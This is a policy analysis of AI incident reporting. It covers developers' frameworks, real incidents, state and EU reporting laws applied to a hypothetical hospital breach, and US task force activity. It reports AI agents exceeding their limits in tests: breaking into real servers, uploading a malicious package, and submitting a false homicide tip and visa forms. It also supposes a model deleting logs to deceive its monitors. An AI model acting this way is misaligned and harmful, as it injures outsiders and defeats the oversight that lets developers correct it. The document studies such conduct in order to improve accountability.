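The slow track is the weak point because cases that affect outsiders are more likely to be complex. The cases in which someone else urgently needs information therefore tend to have no set date. As Gulf News describes the framework, notifying a third party is a possible result of a long investigation, but it should be one of the first steps on every track.

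The framework is also voluntary, and staff choose which cases to publish. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that voluntary disclosure "has its limits" and that he would rather see lawmakers expand existing laws. OpenAI plans to work with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators to write criteria that are more objective. It is also developing a proposal for reporting safety, security and misalignment incidents to the US government.

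### Three procedures for one event

OpenAI could have handled the misused API keys in three ways. An engineer who saw them as a security flaw would write privately to their owners and probably publish nothing. Under the response plan, lawyers would ask whether using the keys was a reportable breach. Under the misalignment framework, OpenAI would publish an account of the model's behaviour, which is what it did. ITPro's account does not make clear whether OpenAI also told the owners of the keys.

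These procedures are compatible, and a careful employee would follow all three. But the published descriptions don't specify which takes precedence or who checks that all three have started. For example, an alignment researcher might finish a candid public report within 12 business days and assume that the security team had written to the owner.

OpenAI already has a rule for sending incoming reports to the right channel. Its policy on numbering flaws in its own systems excludes problems with a model's behaviour, such as ways to get round its safeguards, which OpenAI directs to other channels. It also pays outsiders who report certain safety problems with its products, and its safety and security teams may pass a submission to each other if it was sent to the wrong programme. A similar rule for outgoing messages would take very little effort.

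A written rule doesn't guarantee that a company will handle reports well. OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of flaws in its own systems within three business days, but independent researchers told Frenkel and colleagues that the company initially disregarded their reports of bugs that exposed employees' internal communications. OpenAI may have acknowledged the reports on time without acting on them.

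### What OpenAI did after the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's quickest known response to a break-in by its agents was in July. The agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July. According to a technical report OpenAI published later, the company worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. It disclosed this publicly the next day.

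OpenAI took one day, compared with the 29 or more that Services Australia waited, but it may have been fast mainly because Hugging Face would probably have identified the source anyway. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was looking for the intruder, whereas nobody was looking for one in the Medicare portal.

OpenAI told reporters that the same breach would have gone to the Large Investigation track under the new framework (The Korea Times, *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*, 2026). The framework would therefore have allowed OpenAI to publish much later than it did.

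The changes OpenAI promised after the breach included assigning responsibility for incidents and notifying affected parties. The misalignment framework partly fulfils the promise to notify, since investigators must now ask whether an event affected anyone outside the company. But press accounts of the framework mention neither a named person responsible for sending the notice nor a deadline for sending it.

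OpenAI's record since July is mixed. The Business Times notes that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents, including the one involving RubyGems, only after outsiders made them public. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In September, Frenkel and colleagues had counted "a dozen or so". Bonta may be using a broader definition, and his number is an allegation in a lawsuit. Outsiders can't reconcile the two counts without a complete list from OpenAI.

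OpenAI has since given four independent evaluators access to its internal systems. One of them, Apollo Research, will see behaviour flagged by OpenAI's monitors and records of how staff intervened. Apollo might notice an incident that nobody reported, but it isn't clear whether it could warn the affected party itself.

### What the other developers publish

California's law requires the largest developers to describe how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, so Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI should each have a section like OpenAI's. The safety frameworks they are better known for mostly address the earlier question of when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards.

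In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind aimed to share information with governments if a model reached a dangerous level of capability and posed a material, unmitigated risk to public safety. In its August 2025 Risk Management Framework, xAI said it might take steps such as notifying law enforcement if it learned of an imminent and significantly harmful event. Meta's February 2025 Frontier AI Framework was mainly about whether to develop or release a model, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has mainly been about matching safeguards to capabilities.

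Provisions like these are meant for catastrophes and would have been little use to the moderator of a German wiki or a government agency with a badly written web form. But Anthropic has handled several minor incidents publicly, so its conduct can partly stand in for a written procedure.

### Twenty visa forms and a false tip

In October 2026 Anthropic told American authorities about incidents in which its models had misused websites without breaking into anything. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) reports that a model in testing submitted 19 nonimmigrant visa applications through the State Department's live website in August 2025, and that another application followed in May 2026. Entrepreneur's *Claude Submitted a Fake Homicide Tip to Police* reports that the applications were incomplete and the department never processed them. Anthropic's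 own post describes a model that couldn't use a dummy government form, found the real website and submitted the form there. The company didn't name the agency.

The other incident happened on 18 July 2026, during an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 interacted with randomly selected websites. The model found a Philadelphia police form for tips about unsolved murders, wrote that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description, and submitted the tip without a name or contact details. A spam filter caught the tip before any investigator saw it. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything with destructive consequences. The instructions did not rule out filling in forms, according to Reporter.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*.

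Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* gives most of the dates for Philadelphia:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers the false tip and stops the test |
| 7 October | It notifies the Philadelphia police |
| 8 October | It meets the police; it also contacts the State Department about the visa forms |
| 9 October | The police issue a public statement, which mentions that Anthropic plans a report |
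| By 10 October | Anthropic's own account is public |

Anthropic also informed the White House, but the press accounts don't give the date. The affected agencies heard before the public, which is the right order, though the police may have been the first to tell the public about the false tip.

The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. Of the 81 days between the tip and the notice, 72 passed before Anthropic learned of the tip, so most of the delay was a failure of monitoring. Anthropic then took nine days to tell the police. On 6 October, the day before it did so, Dave Orr promised the Australian committee that the company would report incidents within days. Nine days arguably fits that promise, and Orr was talking about Australia, but a police chief in Philadelphia who read his testimony would probably have expected a call sooner.

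The equivalent figure for the visa forms is unknown because press accounts do not include the date Anthropic discovered them. The State Department learned of the first 19 forms about 14 months after the model submitted them.

This is partly because of the order in which Anthropic searched its records. In July it began with cyber security tests, then looked more widely for incidents of similar severity and found none, and then looked for milder cases. Starting with the most serious incidents is sensible, but it means that agencies affected by minor ones hear last. A minor incident can also be a near miss. The false tip, for example, could have sent detectives after an innocent person if the filter had let it through. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) counts events that could have caused harm as incidents.

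Anthropic told every agency involved even though its models had breached no security, whereas OpenAI had kept quiet about the wiki because no security had been breached. It is too early to conclude that Anthropic has the better procedure, because it acted a month after the wiki story had shown how damaging silence could be, and in the same week that a White House task force told the industry such notices were mandatory.

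The comparison below sets OpenAI's written procedures beside Anthropic's observed practice:

| | OpenAI: legal reporting | OpenAI: software flaws | OpenAI: misalignment | Anthropic: practice, July to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountable role | Two legal entities; no named owner for an incident | Security program manager | Safety and alignment teams | Not public |
| Trigger | An AI safety incident that meets a law's criteria | A confirmed flaw | A case that an employee flags | A search of test transcripts finds contact with a real system |
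| Recipient | Authorities; others if advisable | Owner; sometimes CISA or a similar body | The public; possibly affected parties | Affected parties first, then the public; the White House in October |
| Deadline | Whatever the law sets | None | 6 or 12 business days; none for complex cases | None known; 9 days in Philadelphia |
| Partial information | No published rule | Confirm before sending | May publish before the investigation ends | Published its current understanding in July and promised updates |
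| Public account | Outreach only if required or advisable | Usually only with the owner's consent | A report on each case that staff select | Blog posts |

None of OpenAI's three procedures sets a fixed number of days for notifying an affected party after discovery. Anthropic may have such a rule internally, but Orr didn't cite one when the Australian committee gave him the chance.

### The tests with Irregular

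One faulty test environment can affect several developers. On 30 July Anthropic announced that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cyber security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that Anthropic had run the tests with a contractor called Irregular, and that a misunderstanding between the two had left the environment connected to the internet. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access. One attacked a real company's website in four runs, and another uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public registry of Python software, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*.

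Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Neither Anthropic nor the three organisations had noticed the intrusions before that week. Anthropic told the organisations and Irregular on Monday 27 July, and the public on Thursday, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Anthropic's quick disclosure left its first account incomplete. To save time, it had relied on AI agents to search the transcripts, and they missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found those runs in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and they included a fourth intrusion, from January 2026. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Disclosing quickly still seems better than checking for a month, as OpenAI did in the Medicare case. Three organisations could start looking at their systems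 in July, and the later discovery of a fourth case did not make their notices less useful. The fourth organisation had to wait, and it might have waited longer if Anthropic had not been preparing material for an outside evaluator.

According to Frenkel and colleagues, Google and Meta have also revealed that their models escaped test environments and attacked other systems. Both companies had incidents connected with Irregular, which they disclosed on different dates from Anthropic. Google did so only after a press report. The Indian Express says Meta's disclosure, like Anthropic's, came months after the events.

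Several organisations knew part of what had happened. The victims, as far as is known, had noticed nothing. Anthropic understood the cause by late July but presumably didn't know which other developers had used a similar set-up, so its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) encouraged other AI labs to review their own tests. Anthropic also publicly named the contractor involved, Irregular, which gave Irregular's other customers a specific reason to check.

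Irregular was in the best position to warn all its customers. It knew who they were, and by 27 July at the latest it knew that at least one of its test environments had been open to the internet. It could have called every customer that day and asked them to check whether their tests had internet access. Contractors usually owe their clients confidentiality, but this request would have revealed nothing about Anthropic.

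It is not publicly known whether Irregular made those calls. If it did, Meta and Google may have known for some time before they disclosed anything. If it didn't, the contracts may be inadequate; they could require a contractor to tell all its customers promptly about a fault in a shared test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company halted its external cyber security evaluations after the incidents, but this did not affect tests that other developers were still running.

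## What reports does one incident require, to whom and by when?

Any duty Irregular had to warn its other customers came from its contracts. Developers increasingly have legal duties to report incidents to named recipients by set deadlines. A small change in the facts can bring in several of these laws or none, so this section uses an invented incident to show which ones apply.

In a hypothetical case, a San Francisco developer listed on an American stock exchange is testing an experimental version of a model it already sells in Europe. At 9am on Monday 1 February 2027, an engineer reading the test logs finds that two weeks earlier the experimental version got into a Portuguese hospital operator's server and copied an appointments file with the names and diagnoses of 300 patients. The logs show no sign of damage, and nobody in Portugal has complained.

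The developer, which knew about the break-in on Monday, phones the hospital at 8am on Tuesday. It first learns of an injury at 8am on Thursday, when the hospital phones back. The model's queries had frozen the appointments system for six hours, and a patient missed her dialysis and ended up in intensive care.

### Three states, one definition

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is already in force. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, takes effect the same day, although some of its other duties start a year later. All three laws cover companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that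 this covers effectively every major frontier developer in the world, because people in those states can use their models.

The three acts require reports of a "critical safety incident", which they define in almost identical words. It means any of the following:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident such as an AI cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.
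- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The facts on Monday fit none of these. The model broke into a hospital's server, but it hurt nobody as far as the developer knows, and it didn't deceive the developer. Based on the published facts, California wouldn't have required a report of the Medicare breach either.

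Thursday's facts probably fit the third category. None of the acts defines "loss of control", so the developer could argue that its staff never lost control because they could have stopped the test at any time. A regulator would answer that the model entered a hospital's server without being told to and that nobody noticed for two weeks, which seems the better argument.

If the logs also showed that the model had deleted records of the break-in to fool the developer's monitors, the fourth category might apply even without an injury. But someone at the company would have to conclude that the deletion showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and few employees will want to put that in writing while the company is publicly calling the model safe.

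California allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident. Illinois allows 72 hours from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. New York also allows 72 hours, from that point or from a determination that an incident has occurred. All three periods probably start with Thursday's phone call.

That call came only because the developer had chosen to phone the hospital. None of the three acts requires a developer to notify the affected party or ask whether anyone was hurt. A developer that fixes its test environment without contacting anyone may never learn that it has a reportable incident. Because the duty to report depends on information that the victim has, the acts give developers an incentive not to ask.

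All three acts also require a developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as a police force with jurisdiction, within 24 hours of learning that a critical safety incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone. But except in cases of deception, an event becomes a critical safety incident only once it has caused harm. Read literally, the rule doesn't cover a model that is inside a hospital's systems but hasn't yet injured anyone. Lawmakers presumably didn't intend this, and a sensible developer would call the police anyway.

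New York's act is also limited to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, so a developer without staff or servers there could argue that the act doesn't cover an unreleased test version. California and Illinois clearly expect reports about unreleased models, because their forms cover whether the incident involved internal use.

Apart from that, the forms require only the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" describing it. The developer doesn't have to name the hospital. Members of the public can use the same forms, so the hospital could itself report the incident to California, though officials are required to review only the reports from developers.

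Smaller developers must also report, but under these acts only developers with annual revenue above $500 million face fines for not reporting. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and, in New York and Illinois, $3 million for later ones.

New York and Illinois also make these larger developers name a point of contact and two substitutes. The contact answers questions from the state and other government bodies, but the acts don't make that person responsible for sending incident reports. The states publish a list of registered developers without the contact details, so the hospital couldn't use it to find someone to call.

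### Europe's two duties

The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based (amended text published by Osborne Clarke, 2026). Providers of models with "systemic risk", the EU's category for the most capable ones, must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) noted that the Act doesn't define an ordinary "incident" or require anyone to report one.

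The code of practice sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), a signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, even if it only reasonably suspects that its model caused the disruption. It has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for the other harms. These periods start when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement.

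Based on what is known on Monday, the developer probably has to report a serious cybersecurity breach by Saturday 6 February. It could argue that copying one file isn't serious, but the file contains diagnoses, and Herbosch considered the Hugging Face breach reportable even though it involved no patients. The EU's duty for general-purpose models is therefore the only AI-specific duty likely to cover the break-in before anyone learns of the injury.

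The patient's injury adds a harm that must be reported within 15 days. The frozen appointments system does not call for a report within two days, because the Act requires the disruption to be irreversible and the system recovered after six hours. It is less certain that these rules apply to a version the developer never released, but Commission guidelines from July 2025 suggest that they do. The guidelines treat later versions that a provider builds from the same original training run as one model.

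The European report is much longer than an American one. According to the Future of Life Institute, it covers a timeline, the harm, the affected parties, the chain of events, the model's involvement, corrective actions and a root cause analysis. The affected parties don't receive the report. The developer must send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It must also keep the reports for at least five years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

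Under Article 73, providers of "high-risk" AI systems must also report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they happened. High-risk systems include some software that decides which emergency patients doctors see first. The San Francisco developer was testing a general agent, so it wouldn't have to file this report. A triage software provider might have to file one if the agent's activity made its software malfunction and injure a patient.

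However, nobody would have to file this report yet in February 2027. According to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amending law that took effect in July 2026 delayed the high-risk obligations. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as triage, it delayed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. For AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, it delayed them by 12 months, to 2 August 2028. The law did not change the start dates of the duties on general-purpose models.

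### Investors and patients

A listed company in the United States must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, as CNA explains. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires companies to make that decision without unreasonable delay.

The SEC's definition covers threats to the company's own systems or the information in them. It may not cover a model leaving a test environment and entering someone else's server, even if the news lowers the share price. If the model had also compromised the developer's own network while leaving the test environment, the rule could apply. The developer might still choose to tell investors, since an injured patient and a possible lawsuit could matter to them.

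Data-breach law mostly puts the duty to report on the organisation that held the data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the hospital operator must notify the Portuguese data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. That exception hardly applies to 300 stolen diagnoses, and the operator will probably have to tell the patients too. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the limit to 96 hours and creating a single entry point for such reports.

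The hospital didn't know about the breach until the developer phoned, so its 72 hours started then. If the developer had waited a month to phone, both organisations could still have met their own deadlines, but the patients would have lost a month in which to watch for blackmail or fraud.

All 50 American states also require companies to notify people about leaks of certain personal data, CNA notes. The details vary, but these laws generally protect the state's residents, so they matter here only if the hospital had treated someone who lives in one, such as a Californian on holiday.

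| Rule | Trigger | Start of clock | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Discovery | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Exempt from public records law |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | Determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Exempt from public records law |
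| Illinois SB 315 | Critical safety incident | Reasonable belief | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Exempt from public records law |
| EU code, general-purpose models | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | Awareness of the model's involvement | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office; national authorities as appropriate | Not published |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (postponed) | Serious incident | Awareness | Up to 15 days; less for deaths and critical infrastructure | Market surveillance authority | Not published |
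| US securities rule | Material cybersecurity incident at a listed company | Decision that it is material | 4 business days | Investors, through a public filing | Public |
| GDPR | Personal data breach, unless risk is unlikely | Awareness of the organisation that controls the data | 72 hours | Data protection authority; patients if the risk is high | Authority's copy not published, but patients can talk |
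| US state breach laws | Leak of certain personal data | Varies | Varies | Affected people; some regulators | Varies |

The states may share reports with other officials even though the reports are exempt from public records law. California and Illinois may send them to their legislatures and governors, the federal government and state agencies, but their acts don't mention foreign governments. New York's office may pass them to "other governmental entities", a term broad enough to include a Portuguese agency, but nothing requires it to do so.

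### A crowded week

Counting every calendar day, and using San Francisco time, the developer and the hospital have these deadlines:

| Latest time | Who reports | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 3 February, 8am | Hospital, if the incident counts as significant under the EU's NIS2 cyber security rules | National cyber security authority |
| Friday 5 February, 8am | Hospital | Data protection authority |
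| Saturday 6 February | Developer | EU AI Office |
| Sunday 7 February, 8am | Developer | New York and Illinois |
| Wednesday 10 February | Developer, if the securities rule applies and it decided on Thursday that the incident was material | Investors |
| Friday 19 February | Developer | California |

The developer could meet all of its deadlines by working through the weekend. California's extra 12 days are of limited help, because a company that tells Illinois on Sunday that it reasonably believes a critical safety incident has occurred can't easily tell California two weeks later that it has only just discovered one. The shortest deadline therefore largely determines the timetable for a company covered by all three acts.

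The staff who know the logs best will spend much of that week answering lawyers' questions. The hospital also needs their help, and its first report is due before any of the developer's. If the developer lets nobody talk to outsiders until its regulatory filings are ready, the hospital will have to report to its own authorities without knowing what the model did.

Some duties conflict more directly. The hospital will want the developer to delete the copied file, since the developer has no right to 300 people's diagnoses. But the file is also evidence, and after the Hugging Face breach, 15 American states demanded that evidence be preserved, as The Next Web reports. The developer could keep one encrypted copy that only a few named people can open, and ask the Portuguese authority to approve this arrangement.

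A public securities filing might also conflict with a hospital's request for silence while it repairs its server. The SEC's rule doesn't require technical details that would hamper the repair. The US attorney general can approve a delay if disclosure would endanger national security or public safety, but a foreign hospital's preference wouldn't be enough to justify one.

### The same facts in different words

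New York requires the developer to explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, so its lawyer has to write something like "we lost control of our model, and a patient was injured". In a securities filing, the company would describe the incident's likely effect on its finances. In its NIS2 warning, the hospital has to say, where applicable, whether it suspects unlawful or malicious acts. The hospital may well answer yes, because someone stole its files, while the developer tells the AI Office that its model malfunctioned and nobody intended any harm.

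Companies know that these descriptions, even if all true, can cause trouble when a journalist or a court compares them. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* reports the Commission's position that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but adds that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. New York's act preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone or something else was responsible for the harm. Neither assurance would prevent a patient's lawyer from using the report if she obtained a copy.

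The 72-hour deadlines also mean that first reports will contain mistakes. All three state acts let a developer file an amended report when it learns more, and the EU code expects updates. If the developer tells New York on Sunday that the model copied one file and tells California twelve days later that it copied three, it should correct the New York report too, although the acts don't require it to.

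### When the victim is elsewhere

If the hospital were in Brazil, the GDPR and NIS2 would not normally apply, though Brazil has its own data protection law. The American state acts would still apply, because they don't depend on where the harm occurred. The EU's position would be uncertain. The Act's definition of a serious incident isn't expressly limited to harm in Europe, but the AI Office might have little interest in a Brazilian server. In Australia, the government's planned duty would eventually cover such cases.

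If the patient had also received her dialysis on time, the developer might owe no report to anyone. CNA similarly says that a company may have no clear obligation to disclose alarming behaviour in tests if it causes no data breach, investor impact or consumer harm. The EU code has a similar gap, as the wiki episode showed.

High thresholds spare a state emergency office from false alarms. But unauthorized entry into someone else's computer is a fairly clear event, and much rarer than an odd line in a test log. Requiring a short notice to the system's owner whenever it happens would catch the Portuguese case on Monday, without anyone having to judge catastrophic risk.

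### Proposals in Congress

No federal law generally requires AI developers to report dangerous behaviour, although a White House task force told the industry in October 2026 that notices were mandatory. Representative Nathaniel Moran's proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would reportedly give developers seven days to report to the Department of Commerce, which would then have 48 hours to inform Congress of the most serious cases. The sponsor of a federal bill on reporting behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill", according to CNA. Such early reporting would fill part of the gap in the state acts because it wouldn't depend on an injury.

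In September, senators were also considering a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary seek evidence that companies were taking precautions. The duty would concern prevention more than reporting.

A federal law would not automatically end the state reports unless Congress overrode them. California may accept compliance with a federal rule in place of its own if the federal reporting requirements are substantially equivalent or stricter. A seven-day federal deadline might meet that standard, since California allows 15 days. It would probably fail in New York and Illinois, where developers have 72 hours. Illinois also requires the federal rule to include independent audits. So if the Moran bill passed with its reported seven-day deadline and did not override state law, developers might file a federal report instead of California's, but they would probably still have to report to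 New York and Illinois.

If New York accepted a federal rule, developers would still have to send its office a copy of each federal report when they file it. In all three states, a developer that opts into an accepted federal rule and then breaks it also violates the state act.

### Are so many reports worth having?

The law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that New York's law creates "another unique state standard". Critics of overlapping duties argue that they cost money, slow down the response and lead to contradictory filings. Writing the state reports should take little time, because the forms are short. Most of the work is probably in deciding whether an event qualifies, which takes senior lawyers and engineers away from the incident. Nobody has much experience of this yet under the New York and Illinois acts.

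Contradictions are a more serious worry. OpenAI gave two accounts of whether its model had obtained credentials from the Medicare portal, even though Australia was the only government it was writing to about that breach. A company with six recipients and three deadlines in one weekend will find it harder to keep its reports consistent. One person can keep a dated list of confirmed facts for every report to draw on, whatever legal terms the lawyers then add.

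The best argument for overlap is that the recipients have different jobs. A data protection authority looks after the patients, the AI Office can examine the model, and investors need to know what the incident may cost. If only one of them received a report, it would not do the others' work. Overlap also protects against an office that fails to act. The warning about the Medicare portal sat unread in a single inbox for almost 36 hours, and a second recipient might have phoned to ask what was happening.

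This argument is weaker for the three American states, whose officials would receive nearly the same few facts about the same patient in Portugal. A second state report is still useful if the first office ignores the first report, but a third adds little. New York's copying rule gives the same protection with less work, since the developer writes one report and sends it to two places.

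## How do governments receive reports and pass them on?

New York's copying rule makes the developer distribute the report. Where no such rule exists, a government needs an office that companies can find and that will accept their reports. That office must then pass the contents to everyone who has to act on them, from the technicians who run the affected system to the minister who will have to explain what happened.

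A government can be good at receiving reports and still fail to pass them on, partly because the second failure is harder to notice. A company that can't find anyone to call will complain, and a web page and a telephone number will usually fix the problem. If one office receives a report but doesn't pass it on, the company believes it has done its duty, and the other offices don't know they missed anything. OpenAI had no trouble reaching a Services Australia mailbox, but Australia's AI Safety Institute didn't hear about the breach until nine days later.

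### Several addresses in Washington

The Commerce Department's AI centre is the US government's contact for developers who want a model tested. That makes it look like the natural recipient of incident reports, but it doesn't make it the place to report a break-in. The centre opened as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and described it as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research. The Trump administration now calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, so the centre has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

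The centre is also small, with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). A new director lost the job within days in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the centre's parent institute, is now also its acting director.

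On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for developers whose agents do something nobody told them to do. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a developer should notify the owners of all compromised systems, including those that weren't the agent's final target, and make any legally required reports to CISA and law enforcement. It can then voluntarily tell CAISSI and NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center what the agent did without permission, and why.

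This order makes sense for stopping an attack, since CISA can warn other possible victims. But the office most likely to understand the model hears last, and only if the developer chooses to tell it.

The agencies use the term "control incident" for an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures, whether or not anyone outside is affected. A control incident is defined by its source, an AI system, rather than by its target, as a cybersecurity incident is when it affects a computer system or its information. The wiki episode, which OpenAI had filed under research, would probably have counted as a control incident.

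Four days later, NSA (2026) described control incidents more narrowly, as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. An agent that switches off its monitors inside the developer's own network fits the joint definition but arguably not NSA's. A developer should go by the joint document, but an employee who has read only NSA's press release might not report the incident.

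CISA already has an online form for reporting cyber incidents, and most reports made through it are voluntary. According to *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (Pogorelec, 2026), the agency revised the form in November to cut duplicate questions and help analysts decide which reports to read first. Spotting links between reports could matter a lot with AI agents, because one faulty test environment can produce several victims who don't know about one another.

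A cyber incident form is less useful when nobody has broken into a computer. Suppose that an agent in a test uses a real account to order $40,000 of laboratory chemicals from a firm in Ohio. There was no break-in, so CISA has little to investigate. CAISSI would like the transcript, the FBI may want to know who holds the account, and the supplier mostly wants to know whether to ship the order. The developer could easily find contact details for all of them. But the agencies wrote their practices for developers, so the practices explain whom to tell but not which recipients will share information with each other.

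### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced another recipient, the Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates the federal government's approach to AI and answers to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. CBS News names the other leaders as Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. None of the four runs CISA or the Commerce Department, which would receive many of the reports.

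One of the Force's tasks is to review how agencies learn of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) and other failures, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). It also has 120 days to report to Trump on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the government should oversee. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) counts from the first formal meeting on 15 October, which would make the deadline 12 February.

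The Force intervened publicly within a week of its creation. On 9 October, the day after Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications, the Force issued a declaration. In the wording carried by the Polish broadcaster RMF24, it said that notifying those concerned and repairing the harm was not optional and was a critical national security obligation. Clayton demanded that Anthropic be fully transparent with everyone involved, including the public. The leaders said they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

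They don't seem to have had a law behind them. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) notes that the Force has no statutory authority. According to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), the statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement. A president might be able to find a legal basis. In 2023 Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to require developers to report on their most powerful models and their safety tests. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office.

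Officials soon sounded less certain that the duty already existed. A week after the statement, NIST, NSA and CISA called their own reporting practices voluntary. MeriTalk reports that on 17 October Clayton cited the visa applications to explain why the Force was considering mandatory reporting, which implies that reporting was not yet required. A developer's lawyer could reasonably conclude that her company had no duty to report to the Force. The company's head of government affairs would probably advise reporting anyway, because the president listens to the Force's leaders and one of them runs an agency that can sue.

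MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Kupor told CNBC on 12 October that companies should notify the government when problems arise, but that officials were "not just going to sit around" waiting for companies' assurances. He spoke mainly about enforcement when describing which department would then act. He said the task force would coordinate the Justice Department, the FTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission under existing law, according to The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI*. The task force plans a committee for this, according to UA.News' *President Trump’s task force to commission report on AI risks*. The committee could settle which department takes a case, but a hospital with a frozen appointments system would need technical help before any prosecution.

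The Justice Department has done the most to organise how it shares information. A memorandum of 13 October created a task force as the department's "principal point of contact" with the Super Intelligence Force. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains that, at the task force's request, prosecutors should tell it when they seek to open an AI investigation and again before they seek charges. This is a sound way to pass information on, because the same office represents the department and can find out what its branches are doing.

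Companies may also become more guarded because the FBI sits on the task force, and developers will assume that whatever they tell the White House can reach the FBI. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that a candid report of what engineers knew and when could be as valuable to a prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident.

### What has followed the October warning

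At its first meeting, the Force assigned Michael to build a system through which developers warn the government of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The system's scope differs from that of the joint practices, because NIST, NSA and CISA don't treat an action directed by an attacker as the primary cause of a control incident. Staff often won't know on the first day whether an attacker was involved, so if the two routes keep different scopes, a developer may have to establish the cause before it knows where to report, and that kind of checking delayed the Medicare notice.

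On 12 November Michael told Trump's AI task force about progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents. The members also discussed how to encourage banks, power companies and other critical infrastructure operators to report weaknesses and attacks without fear of legal consequences. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* doesn't mention a dedicated reporting portal.

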